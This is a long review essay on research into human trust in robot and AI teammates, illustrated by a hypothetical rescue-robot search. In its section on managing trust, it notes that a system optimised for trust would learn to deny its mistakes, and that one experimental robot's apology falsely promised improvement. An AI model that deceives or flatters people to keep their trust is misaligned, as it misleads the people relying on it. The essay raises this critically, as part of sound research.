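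The committee still proposes situation structures as a basis for research. Two experiments on trust may produce different results because participants faced a coordination problem in one and a conflict of goals in the other, and a table for each would show that difference. The committee also wants field studies, including anthropological ones, to find out which situations arise at work, followed by research on how an AI system could maintain cooperation where competition is likely.

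### Strain tests and directability

Suppose the commander asks the robot to go back down two floors and relay radio messages for a paramedic. The detour uses battery power that the robot needs for mapping. If the robot goes, it passes a strain test, because it helps a teammate even though this sets back its own task. Passing such tests strengthens trust between people, since a partner who cared only about their own goal would have refused.

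The same inference is weaker when the partner is a machine. When a colleague gives up her rest to help, she shows something about what she values, and her values will probably be the same tomorrow. The robot's detour shows only a rule in its planner, which an engineer could change between shifts. A manufacturer could also program a robot to make small sacrifices to win people over. Even so, the commander has learned that this robot, with its present software, will put a teammate's request before the map, which she could not have learned from watching it map a hundred rooms.

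The committee wants researchers to use cooperation as a measure of trust. It argues that counting how often a person follows or overrides a machine suits jobs with fixed roles. In a team with changing goals, it says, researchers should also record, without interrupting the work, when one member gives something up for another.

Another of its proposals concerns directability, which the researchers Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw define as the ability to influence others' behaviour and be influenced in turn. Much recent work has tried to make AI systems transparent or explainable. A screen that shows the robot's planned route makes the robot more transparent, but the operator also needs a way to change the route if it is wrong. The robot can influence the operator too, for example by getting her to check a gas reading before she sends anyone in. How a team should agree on such changes,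 and who may make them, is a separate problem.

The committee presents most of this as its own judgement about what researchers should study, and reports no experiment showing that people's trust is better founded when a system is more directable. The reverse could be true, since a crew that had planned around earlier instructions might lose confidence in a robot that obeys every late one.

### The two hospitals

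Chiou tested part of the relational account in a microworld, a simplified simulation that changes as people act in it. Each participant assigned patients and staff to rooms in one hospital, while an automated agent did the same in the hospital next door. Every patient needed a nurse as well as a doctor or surgeon, but the participant had only three nurses for six rooms and had to borrow nurses from the other hospital to fill them all. The two hospitals were busy at different times, so each could help the other.

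In the first experiment, 36 people each did four eight-minute trials, two with a more cooperative agent and two with a less cooperative one. The more cooperative agent granted every request for staff when it had one or two patients waiting, 75% when it had three or four, and 50% when it had five or six. The less cooperative agent granted 50%, 25% and none at the same patient numbers. The more cooperative agent also checked that the participant had the right person free before asking, while the other asked whenever it was short of staff.

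Chiou measured how often people asked for staff, how often they agreed to lend them, and how many patients the hospitals treated. When people had the staff requested, they granted 36% of the cooperative agent's requests and 23% of the other agent's. The two hospitals together treated significantly more patients when the agent was cooperative, though the difference was small.

People lent the cooperative agent about 19% fewer staff than it had lent them, but lent the less cooperative agent about 10% more than they had received. The cooperative agent was harder to match because it lent more, and Chiou considers the results on reciprocity inconclusive.

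In a second experiment, another 36 people started with the busy period. As in the first experiment, together the hospitals treated more patients when the agent was cooperative. Participants were slow to ask for help, and their requests peaked only towards the end of the busy period, when patients had built up. They still lent staff when the agent asked. Chiou suggests that people under pressure narrow their attention to their own work, which discourages asking for help more than giving it. If that holds in the damaged building, a robot that offers help only on request will be idle when the operator most needs it.

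Chiou then tested a version with 50 people in which the two sides could give each other staff but not request them. More staff moved between the hospitals than in the earlier version, and joint scores were higher. However, Chiou had also redesigned the interface, so the new rule may not explain all of the improvement.

These results are the best evidence here for the relational view, because the two agents differed in how they shared but not in how fast they treated patients. A count of scheduling errors would not have predicted the change in people's behaviour. But a supporter of the learning view could count granted requests as successes and refusals as failures. The cooperative agent granted 54% of people's requests for staff it had, and the other granted 28%, so Guo and Yang's model would then also predict more trust in the cooperative agent. The experiment shows that a record of an agent's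 performance should include how it shares, but it doesn't rule out that people's trust comes from such a record.

Chiou inferred trust from lending rather than measuring it directly, on the grounds that a person who lends a nurse risks not getting one back. The low figure with the less cooperative agent may reflect need rather than distrust, because people who had received fewer staff had fewer to spare.

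The larger gap is that the hospitals' goals hardly conflicted. Chiou told participants to "treat as many patients as possible", showed them the combined total after each trial, and set demand to keep conflict low. That made the results easier to interpret but left people and agents little to negotiate. Chiou leaves cooperation under conflicting goals to future research. Experiments that align a robot's priorities with a person's come closer to testing this.

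### A robot that offers help

*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) is a pilot study that tested responsiveness in conversation. People solved a mystery with a small talking robot that ran without hidden human control. In the first task, they had five minutes to find a culprit among 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In the second, they had ten minutes to work out a location from technical logs, and could ask the robot for advice.

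The responsive robot offered help when a person seemed stuck or frustrated, encouraged them, and spoke of solving the puzzle together. The neutral one only answered questions and checked in briefly after a silence. Heron and Lau excluded five of the 29 participants from the main analysis because speech recognition had failed in more than 60% of their exchanges. Among the remaining 24, average trust was 67 out of 100 with the responsive robot and 39 with the neutral one. On a second questionnaire, which asked more about the robot's performance, the averages were 77 and 59.

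Performance differed much less between the two robots. People solved 66% of the task with the responsive robot and 60% with the neutral one, not a significant difference. On the suspect task, where they needed the robot, 9 of 14 people succeeded with the responsive version and 3 of 10 with the neutral one. That difference was not significant either, though a study this small could easily miss a real benefit.

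The trust result is also less certain than it appears from the averages. When Heron and Lau included all 29 people, their estimate of the effect on the first questionnaire fell from about 15 points to 7, with a 95% interval from −2 to 17. Assignment to the two robots was only partly random, because replacements took the places of absentees. The responsive robot also gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral one, so people may have trusted it for its advice, its sympathy, or both. Each session took about half an hour, so the study provides evidence only about how trust starts.

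The study illustrates a common worry about relational language. The responsive robot told people, for example, that it could tell they were frustrated. If such words raise trust while performance stays the same, people may be trusting the machine too much because they believe it cares about them when it does not. Heron and Lau found that expressions of empathy correlated with higher trust, while task accuracy had no significant correlation with overall trust. However, the correlation with empathy largely reflects the difference between the two robots, because the neutral one never expressed any.

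Defenders of the relational view can answer that responsivity means adapting effectively, and sympathy that helps nobody is not effective. They can also describe cooperation without referring to feelings. When Chiou measured reciprocity, she counted nurses lent and returned, without assuming that either side had any particular attitude. That approach works for staff exchanges, but it is less convincing for a robot whose designers have written sympathetic lines for it.

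It would help to have a measure that separates useful adaptation from pleasant manners. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, acknowledge that critics want the relational view in a more testable form and that they know of no instrument for measuring responsivity. (This Lee is Jessica Lee, not John Lee.) They are developing one from five working criteria. A responsive machine should:

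- have the resources for its task and admit in time when it lacks them;
- anticipate what its human partner needs or has failed to notice;
- make clear who is doing what;
- keep track of changes around it;
- put shared goals first, even when they conflict with its partner's local goals.

Under the last criterion, a responsive robot need not always do what its operator wants. If the operator wanted to keep the robot near her own crew but the commander's plan needed it in the east wing, the robot should go to the east wing. But nobody can apply the criterion until somebody has decided which goals are shared, and at one in the morning that is in dispute.

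Chiou and Jessica Lee began with 15 problems their team knew from experience and grouped them into the five criteria. They then searched for published support, found 2,981 titles and prioritised 315. They report finding substantial support for all five criteria and no study that revealed a gap, although some of the finer points were much harder to support than others. The criteria are so broad that a search of this size would probably have found some support for each. A better test will be whether people who score the same robot with the finished tool agree, and whether their scores predict anything about later work with it.

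### Goodwill as a store

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens to a relationship over months, but *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) offers a theory. Its central idea is relationship equity, an "emotional resource" that predicts the goodwill between two parties. Each helpful or considerate act adds to this equity, and each failure or slight reduces it. The balance then affects how each party interprets what the other does next.

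The idea comes from research on people, especially John Gottman's studies of couples. Researchers plot the running total of positive minus negative expressions during a conversation, and couples whose total keeps rising tend to do better. De Visser and colleagues cite similar findings for work teams and suggest in passing that relationship equity is best understood as the area under the plotted line.

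That suggestion implies, though they do not spell it out, that an early failure does far more harm than a late one. Suppose the robot does four considerate things and one inconsiderate thing, each worth one point. If the bad act comes last, the running totals are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, which add up to 13. If it comes first, they are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Both sequences end at 3, but the early failure lowers every later total. In Guo and Yang's model, the order does not affect the final level of trust, and in a model that discounts old evidence, the late failure does more harm. An experiment that varied only the order of events could distinguish between these three predictions.

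The main prediction of de Visser and colleagues' theory is that a relationship with plenty of goodwill can absorb a failure, while one with negative equity may suffer badly from even a small one. The learning view also predicts the first effect, since in Guo and Yang's model a failure barely affects someone with a long record of successes, but it does not predict the second. In the earlier example, a failure after ten successes lowered the newcomer's trust from 0.75 to 0.67. After ten failures, one more would lower it only from 0.14 to 0.13, because the newcomer would already expect the robot to fail.

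The two may be describing different things. A crew that expects nothing of a robot can hardly lower its expectations, but it can still lose patience and switch the robot off. To find out, researchers would have to measure goodwill separately from expected performance, and de Visser and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure them. They also say their model is not ready to implement on a computer.

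They also expect partners to rely more on formal work agreements when equity is low. In these agreements, one party owes the other something once a condition is met. For example, once the robot reaches a stairwell, it must ask the operator for permission to continue. They expect the team to need fewer such agreements as goodwill grows, and to rely more on informal understanding. By eleven, the evening crew might therefore let the robot take the stairs without asking, and the midnight crew might bring the rule back.

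Teams may well do this, but they shouldn't always. The rule about stairwells guards against unsafe stairs, and a pleasant evening doesn't make the stairs any stronger. Software also creates a problem that couples don't have. If engineers replace the robot's planner between searches, the crew may still feel goodwill toward the familiar machine and its name, and so react less strongly to errors that the old planner would never have made.

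### Distrust as something separate

Representing trust as a single balance or score makes distrust a low level of trust. The National Academies committee proposes studying distrust in its own right. It cites experiments in which people's trust split into two clusters when highly reliable automation failed. Their general readiness to trust did not explain the split well. The committee also cites evidence that people can trust and distrust something at the same time, although an influential questionnaire places trust and distrust at opposite ends of one scale.

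The committee's working hypothesis is that suspicion and trust are different modes of thinking. A trusting operator looks for reasons to rely on the robot, while a suspicious one looks for signs that something is wrong. People may switch between the two instead of moving gradually from one to the other. An operator might distrust a system because it performs badly or because an enemy may have hacked it.

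The difference would affect what a crew does next. If the robot has misread several doorways, a run of correct readings should restore confidence. But if the operator suspects that somebody is sending the robot false instructions, correct readings prove little, because an intruder would have reason to let the robot behave well until a critical moment. She would have to check where its instructions are coming from.

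## The view that trust must be kept sufficient for the task at hand

At one in the morning, the crew trust the robot as much as they did a minute earlier, but the work now requires more trust because a mistake could injure someone instead of just spoiling a floor plan. Webb and Hunt start from cases like this. Both the team's trust and the trust the work requires change during a mission, so the team has to manage the gap between them.

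Hunt, Baber and colleagues (2023) proposed trust satisficing in *Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust*, with defence and security teams in mind. "Satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice" that the economist Herbert Simon made popular, means to settle for what is good enough instead of seeking the best. After a failure, a team that satisfices asks whether it still has enough trust for the next task, instead of trying to restore all the trust it lost.

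Webb and Hunt divide trust into three parts: capability, predictability and integrity. Integrity covers whether the robot works for the team's goals, and even a robot that never makes a mistake can lose this part of the team's trust by ignoring a call for help. They also expect trust to shift when nothing has gone wrong, such as when the robot moves out of sight, so a team that waits for a failure before addressing trust may act too late.

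Requiring sufficient trust sets a minimum but no maximum. Webb and Hunt's scheme needs three quantities, though they do not describe it this way: the trust people have, the trust the task requires, and the trust that the robot's ability justifies. If trust is too low for the task and the robot is good enough, the team should build trust. If trust exceeds what the robot's ability justifies, the team should reduce it, even if it is sufficient for the task. If the robot isn't good enough for the task, no justified level of trust will be sufficient, so the team has to change the task or give it to someone else. There are no units for these quantities, so comparing them is a matter of judgement.

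### From briefing to debriefing

Preparation starts with a questionnaire on how much each person trusts the robot. The team then learns how the robot makes decisions and where it is likely to fail, a step Webb and Hunt call trust priming. For instance, a firefighter who pictures the robot as a loyal dog should learn that it runs a simple cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

The team also writes a concept of operations, a document that sets out who decides what and when control should move between person and robot. Webb and Hunt say an unreliable drone near civilians should have little autonomy, while a slow rover mapping an empty building can have a lot. The case of the woman on the third floor is like neither, because a crew that trusts the robot highly would be using it where a mistake could do serious harm. Webb and Hunt's general rule is that people should make morally difficult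 decisions, so high trust alone would not justify leaving the robot in charge.

People have no time for questionnaires once the mission begins, so the system relies on indirect measures of trust. Some are behavioural, such as how often people delegate to the robot, override it or keep their distance from it. Others are physiological, including heart rate, sweating and eye movements. A third group describes the team's communication network. In one of Webb and Hunt's examples, a five-member team counts as "sparse" if its members have, on average, fewer than 1.5 communication links each. Such a team has at most three links in total, too few to connect all five members.

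The network can also suggest how far people trust teammates they have never worked with. If the midnight commander trusts the evening commander, and the evening commander trusts the robot, the system infers that the midnight commander will trust the robot to some extent. The inference is weaker if the evening commander trusts the robot only with mapping.

Each robot combines these signals into two estimates. The "trust-in" estimate measures how far others trust the robot. It falls if, for example, the operator watches the robot more closely and overrides it more often, and the robot might respond by explaining itself. The "trust-out" estimate measures how far the robot should depend on each teammate. It falls if a teammate breaks a safety regulation, and the robot might then monitor that person more closely. The two estimates need separate models because they depend on different evidence.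 For example, an operator can trust the robot completely while being too tired to steer it.

Webb and Hunt propose a Bayesian belief network for each estimate. The network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to every link, and each new observation updates the probability of the hidden state, here trust. In *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024) develop the trust-out side. They ask both whether a teammate can do a task and whether they will, since people may prefer a job that is closer or more interesting. A machine could then take the jobs its partner is least willing to do. They propose testing this in a simulated rescue but report no results.

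The system compares the trust estimates with what the next task requires, and a robot, a teammate or a remote commander can then act on any gap. After the mission, the team reviews the logs and simulates what would have happened if it had acted differently. It can also ask people how much they trusted the robot at each stage and use their answers to correct the weight it gives each indirect measure of trust.

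### Four responses in one night

The team can respond in four ways. It can build or repair trust, or dampen it, which means lowering trust that exceeds the robot's ability. It can use variable autonomy to reduce the trust required, because a robot under someone's control needs less trust than one acting alone. Or it can reassign the task. Here is how these responses might apply to the search, with invented scores out of ten.

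| Time | What has happened | Trust | Required | Justified | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | The crew, who know the robot by reputation, send it to map the ground floor | 5 | 4 | 7 | None |
| 21:00 | After three good hours, the robot enters thick dust | 8 | 5 | 6 | Dampen trust |
| 00:00 | The dust has settled and a new crew takes over | 4 | 5 | 7 | Build trust |
| 01:00 | The robot finds the woman | 5 | 9 | 6 | Lower the requirement |
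| 02:00 | The radio link begins to fail | 5 | 8 | 3 | Reassign the task |
| 04:00 | The operator finds that the robot has skipped the collapsed offices, and corrects its route planner | 3 | 5 | 6 | Repair trust |

At nine, the crew have more than enough trust in the robot for the task, so a system that checked only whether trust was sufficient would do nothing. But they now trust the robot more than they should, and the robot ought to warn them that it may miss people in the dust. At midnight, the new crew could read the evening's log and watch the robot clear two rooms before they leave it to work alone.

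An hour later, even perfectly calibrated trust would not be enough to let the robot guide the woman by itself. The commander decides whether guiding her takes priority over mapping, and the operator takes over the steering. The robot then only has to follow commands and send clear pictures, and a trust of five may be plenty for that. But this depends on the radio link, and when it begins to fail, a firefighter climbs to the second-floor landing to meet the woman and the robot goes back to mapping. At four, the robot can explain why it favoured the wide corridors and search the offices it skipped before anywhere else.

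Having the operator steer lowers the trust the task requires, but she can't study the gas readings while she steers, and the robot gains no record of guiding anyone by itself.

### Why people keep decisions about values

Webb and Hunt would leave the choice between the woman and the map to a person, even if the robot had performed perfectly all night. Hunt and colleagues distinguish three levels: "Principles command; values recommend; goals direct." Principles, meaning laws and regulations, might forbid the robot to enter an unsafe stairwell, but they are unlikely to specify how much risk to unseen people in the east wing is acceptable to save one visible survivor. That decision has to rest on values, and Hunt and colleagues doubt that a robot's values can be aligned with a team's in the way its goals can.

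Webb and Hunt consider the trust a robot would need to decide by itself what a value requires too high to reach, so they have it pass the choice to a person. They reason that the right choice depends on circumstances a programmer cannot foresee, and that someone has to answer for it morally and legally, which a robot cannot do.

The commander may know less than the robot because she has not seen the gas readings, and waiting for her answer uses up time and battery. The robot can send the readings with its question, and the concept of operations can specify what it should do if nobody replies. Asking the commander is also only one way to settle a new goal.

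Getting the robot to ask at all is harder. Webb and Hunt cite work by Verhagen and colleagues on firefighting robots that recognise a "morally sensitive situation" and hand it over to a person. But a robot must already have some grasp of what matters to people to recognise such a situation. If it classified the woman as an obstacle, it would drive round her without asking anyone.

### Three minutes without an answer

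The scheme depends on measuring trust without asking people about it. In *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024) tested whether movement could serve as a measure. Twenty-two people each searched a hall of about 200 square metres with two small rovers, scanning codes to check imaginary gas pipes. They could scan five of the codes alone but needed a robot's help with five others. Two experimenters secretly drove the rovers.

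For half the participants, the robots stopped responding between the third and sixth minutes. One of these people told the researchers, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Afterwards, this group rated their trust at 60.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 81.1 in the group whose communications had worked throughout. Their average had fallen from 73.3 at the start, but the fall was not statistically significant.

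Ultrasound beacons recorded everyone's movements. Whenever a person was within two metres of a robot, the researchers compared their speeds using cross-approximate entropy. This method finds short stretches where two records are similar and measures how often they stay similar at the next reading. A low value means the person and the robot speed up and slow down in similar ways.

In the group that lost contact, people whose movements became less synchronised with the blue robot also lost more trust (a correlation of −0.65 between the rise in entropy and the change in trust). The correlation for the red robot, which people used less, was −0.42 and not significant. The group with working communications showed no significant correlation for either robot.

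This is weak evidence that synchrony can measure trust. Tracking failed for one person in each group, so each correlation uses data from ten people. The researchers also tested four correlations, and four independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about 19% of the time. Webb and colleagues note that people may have needed time to get back into rhythm with a robot, or may have distrusted the communication channel rather than the robots. Two people were driving the robots, so synchrony also depended partly on how they steered.

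Webb and Hunt suggest that synchrony could give early warning of falling trust. The experiment couldn't show that, because participants rated their trust only before and after the search. Testing it would take repeated ratings during the search, to see whether synchrony falls before trust does.

### What repairs trust after a failure

There is more evidence on how to raise trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a four-legged robot helped 30 students build a foam-brick wall. Their average trust in the robot was 65.3 out of 100 after they read about it and 76.5 after it delivered a brick and showed a happy face. Trust fell to 57.0 after the robot failed and rose to 65.6 after it apologized, so the apology restored 44% of the trust lost.

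After the apology, ratings of the robot's warmth and communication returned to the high 70s, while ratings of its competence recovered only to the low 60s. The smaller recovery in competence makes sense because the robot had not yet performed any better. But the study had no group without an apology, so some of the recovery might have come from a few minutes passing.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* compares several messages. Sixteen people sent robots to deliver medicine in a simulated hospital or drove the robots themselves. After a failure, the robot gave a short or long explanation, apologised and promised to do better, or denied that it had made a mistake. The model's estimates of what happened to trust next were:

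| After a delivery by the robot | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Success | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The messages that best protected high trust did not help restore low trust, so a robot would need to determine whether a person's trust was high or low before choosing a message. No message restored low trust as well as a successful delivery did. The smaller differences may be noise. The robots failed a quarter of the time over 60 trials per person, so even if all 16 people had always let them deliver, each message would have followed only about 60 failures.

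In the same model, low trust never became high when people took the controls. When they let the robot deliver, low trust had about an 18% chance of becoming high with each delivery, even with a long explanation after each failure (0.75 × 0.21 + 0.25 × 0.10). Under variable autonomy, a team that takes over whenever trust is low may therefore prevent it from recovering. The model partly assumes this result, because it treats taking control as a sign of low trust, but the mechanism is plausible. Webb and Hunt could reply that the team needs only enough trust for the current task. If the team will use the robot for months, it should also give the robot some low-risk work to do alone.

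People can also lose trust in a robot that hasn't made a mistake. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a 20-minute firefighting game. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help for 30 seconds because it was evacuating someone. It told half the players only "I'm busy" and gave the others the reason. On a ten-point scale, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 without the reason and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it, so the explanation did little to reduce the initial drop. By the end, however, trust had recovered to 7.89 among players who heard the reason, but only to 6.21 among the rest.

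A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, complicates this result. Scores fell by 6.4 points out of 100 without the reason and by 5.8 with it. Webb and colleagues count it in favour of explanation that only the fall without the reason was statistically significant, but the two falls are almost the same size. "I'm busy" is also curt, so part of the benefit may have come from politeness.

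An explanation can damage trust further if people dislike the reason. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) describes experiments with simulated military missions in which a person ran into danger after following an artificial agent's advice. If the agent said it had made an error, people's view of its ability, integrity and benevolence recovered. If it said it had weighed the options and deliberately chosen against its partner's interests, only their view of its ability recovered, and their view of its benevolence fell further. The operator could react the same way if the rescue robot truthfully told her that it had left her crew without support to help the woman.

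Kox found that an agent's expression of regret helped repair trust among civilians but not among Dutch soldiers, some of whom said that soldiers rarely say sorry to one another. When the agent said how certain it was of a warning, such as 80%, both groups generally trusted it more, and civilians lost less trust after an error. Admitting uncertainty seems to make people trust a machine more, so it may not help designers who want to dampen trust.

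People whose trust in a robot recovers may still be less willing to rely on it than on a human partner. In Ching Guo's *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (2026), people built block structures with either a robot or a human. After one mistake, followed by an apology, an explanation and a promise, trust in the robot returned to its starting level. Willingness to rely on the robot seemed to return to its starting level too, but the gap in willingness between the robot and the human partner widened again. A team that needs someone to follow the robot downstairs depends on that person's willingness to rely on it.

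### When the robot fails again

Most ways of repairing trust work less well the second or third time. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an experiment in which no strategy fully restored people's view of a robot's ability or integrity after three violations of trust. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials were consistently the least effective. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) likewise summarises earlier findings that apologies, explanations and promises restore perceived ability and integrity less well as violations accumulate.

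Promises to improve carry a further risk if the robot fails again. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* cites one experiment in which a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that promised and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. A robot that fails after making such a promise has broken its word as well as failed at the task.

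That may explain why the two sets of results on denial disagree. Every trial in the delivery experiment introduced a robot with a new name, so nobody heard the same robot deny a second failure or saw it break its promise. The experiment's estimates therefore measure how people respond to one message from one robot in a fleet, and are a poor guide to how a crew would respond to a single robot it works with all night.

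In the wall-building experiment, 90% of participants would have given the robot another similar task after its first failure, but only 63% after its second. The second apology recovered 38% of the lost trust, compared with 44% for the first. The second failure happened in a different task, counting bricks, so repetition may not have caused these drops.

Acknowledging a fault seems to hold up better. In *Oops, I Did It Again*, 54 people solved puzzles with a robot that failed three times. Trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure and did not change significantly with further failures. When the robot failed to pick up a piece or put one in the wrong place, people trusted it more if it acknowledged a problem. A vague statement that something might have gone wrong worked about as well as a full explanation with a correction. Acknowledgement made no difference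 when the robot froze for 15 seconds and then carried on. But each participant received no acknowledgement after one failure, a vague one after another and a full one after another, so the experiment could not show whether the same words would become less effective with repetition.

After a second similar failure, the rescue robot should either show the operator what it got wrong and let her check the correction, or hand over the task, instead of apologising again.

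### Signals with more than one cause

An indirect measure of trust can also respond to danger or workload. Webb and Hunt list heart rate as a sign of both trust and how dangerous the surroundings are. They also cite evidence that people fix their gaze more after a robot has violated their trust, but note that longer fixations can mean a person feels either secure or uncertain.

Behaviour is also hard to interpret as a sign of trust. In the search with two rovers, people who lost contact with the robots sent them almost three times as many messages as the others did, because they got no answer. A program that treated calls for help as reliance would have reported high trust for the group that trusted the robots less. An operator who stops overriding the robot may trust it more, or she may be too busy to watch it.

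Confusing an operator's distrust of the robot with overload matters because the two problems call for opposite responses. The system might give a distrustful operator more control, but doing the same for an overloaded operator would make her problem worse.

One reply is that a belief network can model the other causes explicitly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator's heart rate jumps 80% of the time if she distrusts the robot or is in danger, and 10% of the time otherwise. The initial chance that she distrusts the robot is 20%. If she is safe and her heart rate jumps, that chance rises to 67% (0.16/0.24). If she is in danger, it stays at 20%, because a jump is equally likely whether or not she distrusts the robot. The network avoids a false alarm, but her heart rate provides no information about her trust when she is in danger, which is when the team most needs it.

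Webb and Hunt would combine several measures and recalibrate them after each mission. That should help with a regular crew, but a crew that has never worked with the robot has no earlier data to calibrate against. In that case, it would be safer for the system to ask the operator what she needs than to act on its estimate.

### Managing trust without manipulating it

A system that can estimate people's trust and choose messages to change it can also mislead them, even when its designers intend no harm. Chen and colleagues' robot dropped bottles on purpose so that people would stop overtrusting it. Trust priming can mislead people too. Webb and Hunt cite research in which telling people what to believe about a chatbot changed how trustworthy they found it, and a false briefing could presumably have the same effect.

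In the delivery experiment, denial was the best way to keep trust high after a single failure, so a program designed only to maximise trust would learn to deny its mistakes. The researchers reject denial when the robot is actually at fault, but they also plan to use their model to design a policy for adjusting trust in real time. Even the most effective repair was partly false. One long explanation assured people that staff had cleaned the robot's camera and that the mistake wouldn't happen again, but the experimenters kept the success rate at 75% throughout.

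Satisficing offers some protection, because the system aims only for sufficient trust rather than as much as possible, but it does not help when the task requires a lot of trust. At one in the morning in the example, trust in the robot is five and the task requires nine. An eloquent message might close that gap without making the robot any better at guiding people. The team therefore needs to limit every attempt to build trust by the third quantity, the trust that the robot's ability justifies. Webb and Hunt seem to want such a limit, since they include dampening and variable autonomy, but their framework does not impose one.

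Some safeguards follow from their own proposals. The concept of operations could list the messages a robot may use and require each to be true. Where possible, the robot should give evidence that the operator can check, such as a photograph of the room it misread. The debriefing could compare trust with performance after each message. If an apology keeps raising the crew's trust while the robot repeats the same mistake, the team should remove the apology and repair the robot.

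## Does trust settle over hours, weeks and months?

If the rescue service keeps the same robot and crews for a year, the learning view predicts that each person's trust should approach a level that depends on how often the robot succeeds, changing most in the first few searches. Guo and Yang's model implies such a level for a robot of constant ability. The relational view gives no reason to expect a final level. The crew and the robot keep making demands of each other, so trust should keep changing with the robot's responses even if its success rate stays the same. If Webb and Hunt are right that trust only has to be sufficient for the task, it may change differently for different tasks. For example, the crew's trust in the robot with maps could grow every month without their trust in it with survivors rising above its level on the first night.

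Settling can mean that the level of trust stops changing or that each new event changes it less. In Guo and Yang's model, the two happen together. But if people discount old evidence, their average trust may stay flat for years while each failure still lowers trust as much as the first few did. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure both average trust and reactions to single events.

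### Four weeks in a partly automated car

Some of the most detailed measurements over weeks come from drivers. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) gave 29 people in the Boston area a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system controls its speed, following distance and lane position, but the driver must stay ready to take over. After about 90 minutes of training, people drove the car as they would their own while cameras recorded them. The researchers measured the share of highway time they spent on distractions that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, eating or adjusting the dashboard controls.

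| Group | Drivers | Time distracted with Pilot Assist on, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist on, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 10 | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| C | 9 | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0 | 7.9 |

Group C was close to its later level in the first fortnight, while groups A and B were still changing in the second. That would fit a habit that settles with practice, since group C spent far more time with the system on. But the figures for groups A and B in the last two weeks come from about an hour and a half of driving by 20 people. The rise in group A was not statistically significant, and in group B the odds of distraction rose by a factor of 4.4 (95% interval 1.2 to 15.8).

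The groups differed in more than practice. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software between groups A and B and again between B and C, though the researchers hadn't asked them to. Trainers stressed the system's limits to the first two groups and its benefits to the third. Reagan and colleagues left out a tenth member of group C, who made no highway trips in the last two weeks, possibly for reasons unrelated to trust.

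The study measured attention, and its results show how hard it is to infer trust from behavior. Pilot Assist's share of highway driving fell in every group, in group B from 13% to 6%. Group B's declining use suggests that its trust fell, but its growing inattention suggests that its trust rose. Researchers therefore need to ask drivers as well as film them. The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* describes a design of this kind, which combined surveys and experimental drives with several weeks on the road for 30 people new to such systems.

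### Pilots and a system that almost never acts

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of slides from a society of air-safety investigators, reports that development had begun by 1983 and that pilots fiercely resisted the system. By May 2017 it had four confirmed "saves". The slides attribute pilots' trust to interviews and surveys, the system's visibility, its transparency and repeated redesign.

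A model that counts successes is hard to apply to Auto-GCAS, because few pilots will ever need the system. Nearly all their direct experience is of flights on which it did nothing, though they can notice a nuisance, when it takes the controls without need. Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, studied what shaped test pilots' trust. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, report from research on pilots that avoiding nuisances was a prominent factor in trust. One pilot thought that a single mistake would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A pilot who did so would never see it work, and so would have no experience to correct their low opinion of it.

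Pilots therefore had to learn about the system's successes mostly from other people. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes press coverage of the first F-16 that the system saved in Syria, and says researchers hoped for more such articles. The learning view can accommodate second-hand successes if they carry some weight. The interviews and redesigns fit the relational view better, because engineers were changing the system in response to what pilots told them.

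None of this evidence is enough to plot how trust changes over time. Over more than thirty years, one generation of pilots replaced another, so pilots as a group could have come to accept the system without any individual changing their mind.

Later work has studied self-flying aircraft over much longer periods. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight-test data from 2021 to 2023. They applied three existing models of trust, including one based on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as temperature within limits. They discuss changes in both people's trust and the threshold of trust, a distinction similar to Webb and Hunt's between the trust a team has and the trust a task requires. This was a case study, and three of the five researchers worked for Ribbit, a Toronto company that develops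 self-flying aircraft. The study is more useful for deciding what to measure in flight than for establishing where trust settles.

### Robots and isolated crews

Robots have worked in offices, hospitals and care homes for long enough to produce good data on how people's trust in them changes, but published data spanning months are hard to find. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) comes closer to that span, with blind people using a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks. According to the paper, most evaluations of navigation aids last only a few hours, and people's early behaviour with a new technology often differs from their settled use of it. Three sessions can show how people's behaviour is changing but can hardly show that it has settled, because a rise of ten points followed by a rise of five might be the start of a plateau or just noise.

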